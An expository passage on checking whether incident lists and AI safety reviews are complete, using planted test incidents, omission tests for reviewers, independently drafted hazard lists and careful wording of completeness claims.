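The auditor can measure completeness by planting test incidents before the staff compile the list. For example, the auditor could add 20 harmless incidents to the logs without telling the staff. If the list includes 14 of them alongside 35 real incidents, the staff found 70% of the planted ones. Assuming they found real incidents at the same rate, there were about 50 real incidents, and about 15 are missing from the list.

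This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted incidents. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 48% to 85%, which puts the total between about 41 and 73. The estimate also applies only to real incidents that resemble the planted ones. If the planted incidents are easier to notice than the real ones, the list will look more complete than it is. The test also doesn't cover incidents that left no trace in the logs.

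A separate test can measure how well the reviewer finds omissions. Someone removes a few known incidents from some copies of the list and checks whether the reviewer names them. Other copies stay complete, to measure how often the reviewer reports omissions when nothing was removed. If the reviewer rarely finds the removed incidents, a review that reports no omissions should not count as evidence that a list is complete, even if the reviewer judges the listed entries accurately.

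Safety reviews of a new AI system are harder because nobody has a complete list of the ways it might cause harm. Reviewers can still ask people with different expertise to write down hazards before seeing the developer's list, then compare the lists and have someone investigate each hazard the developer left out. People who saw the developer's list first would be more likely to edit it than to think of new hazards, just as the programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study mostly edited what they were given.

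The person who signs the review should record the definition of a reportable problem, the sources searched, who looked for omissions and how many planted omissions they found. A statement such as "We found no unlisted incidents in the agent logs from April to June, using a search that detected 14 of 20 planted incidents" lets readers judge how much the search could have missed. Checking the list can't support the claim that "the incident list is complete."
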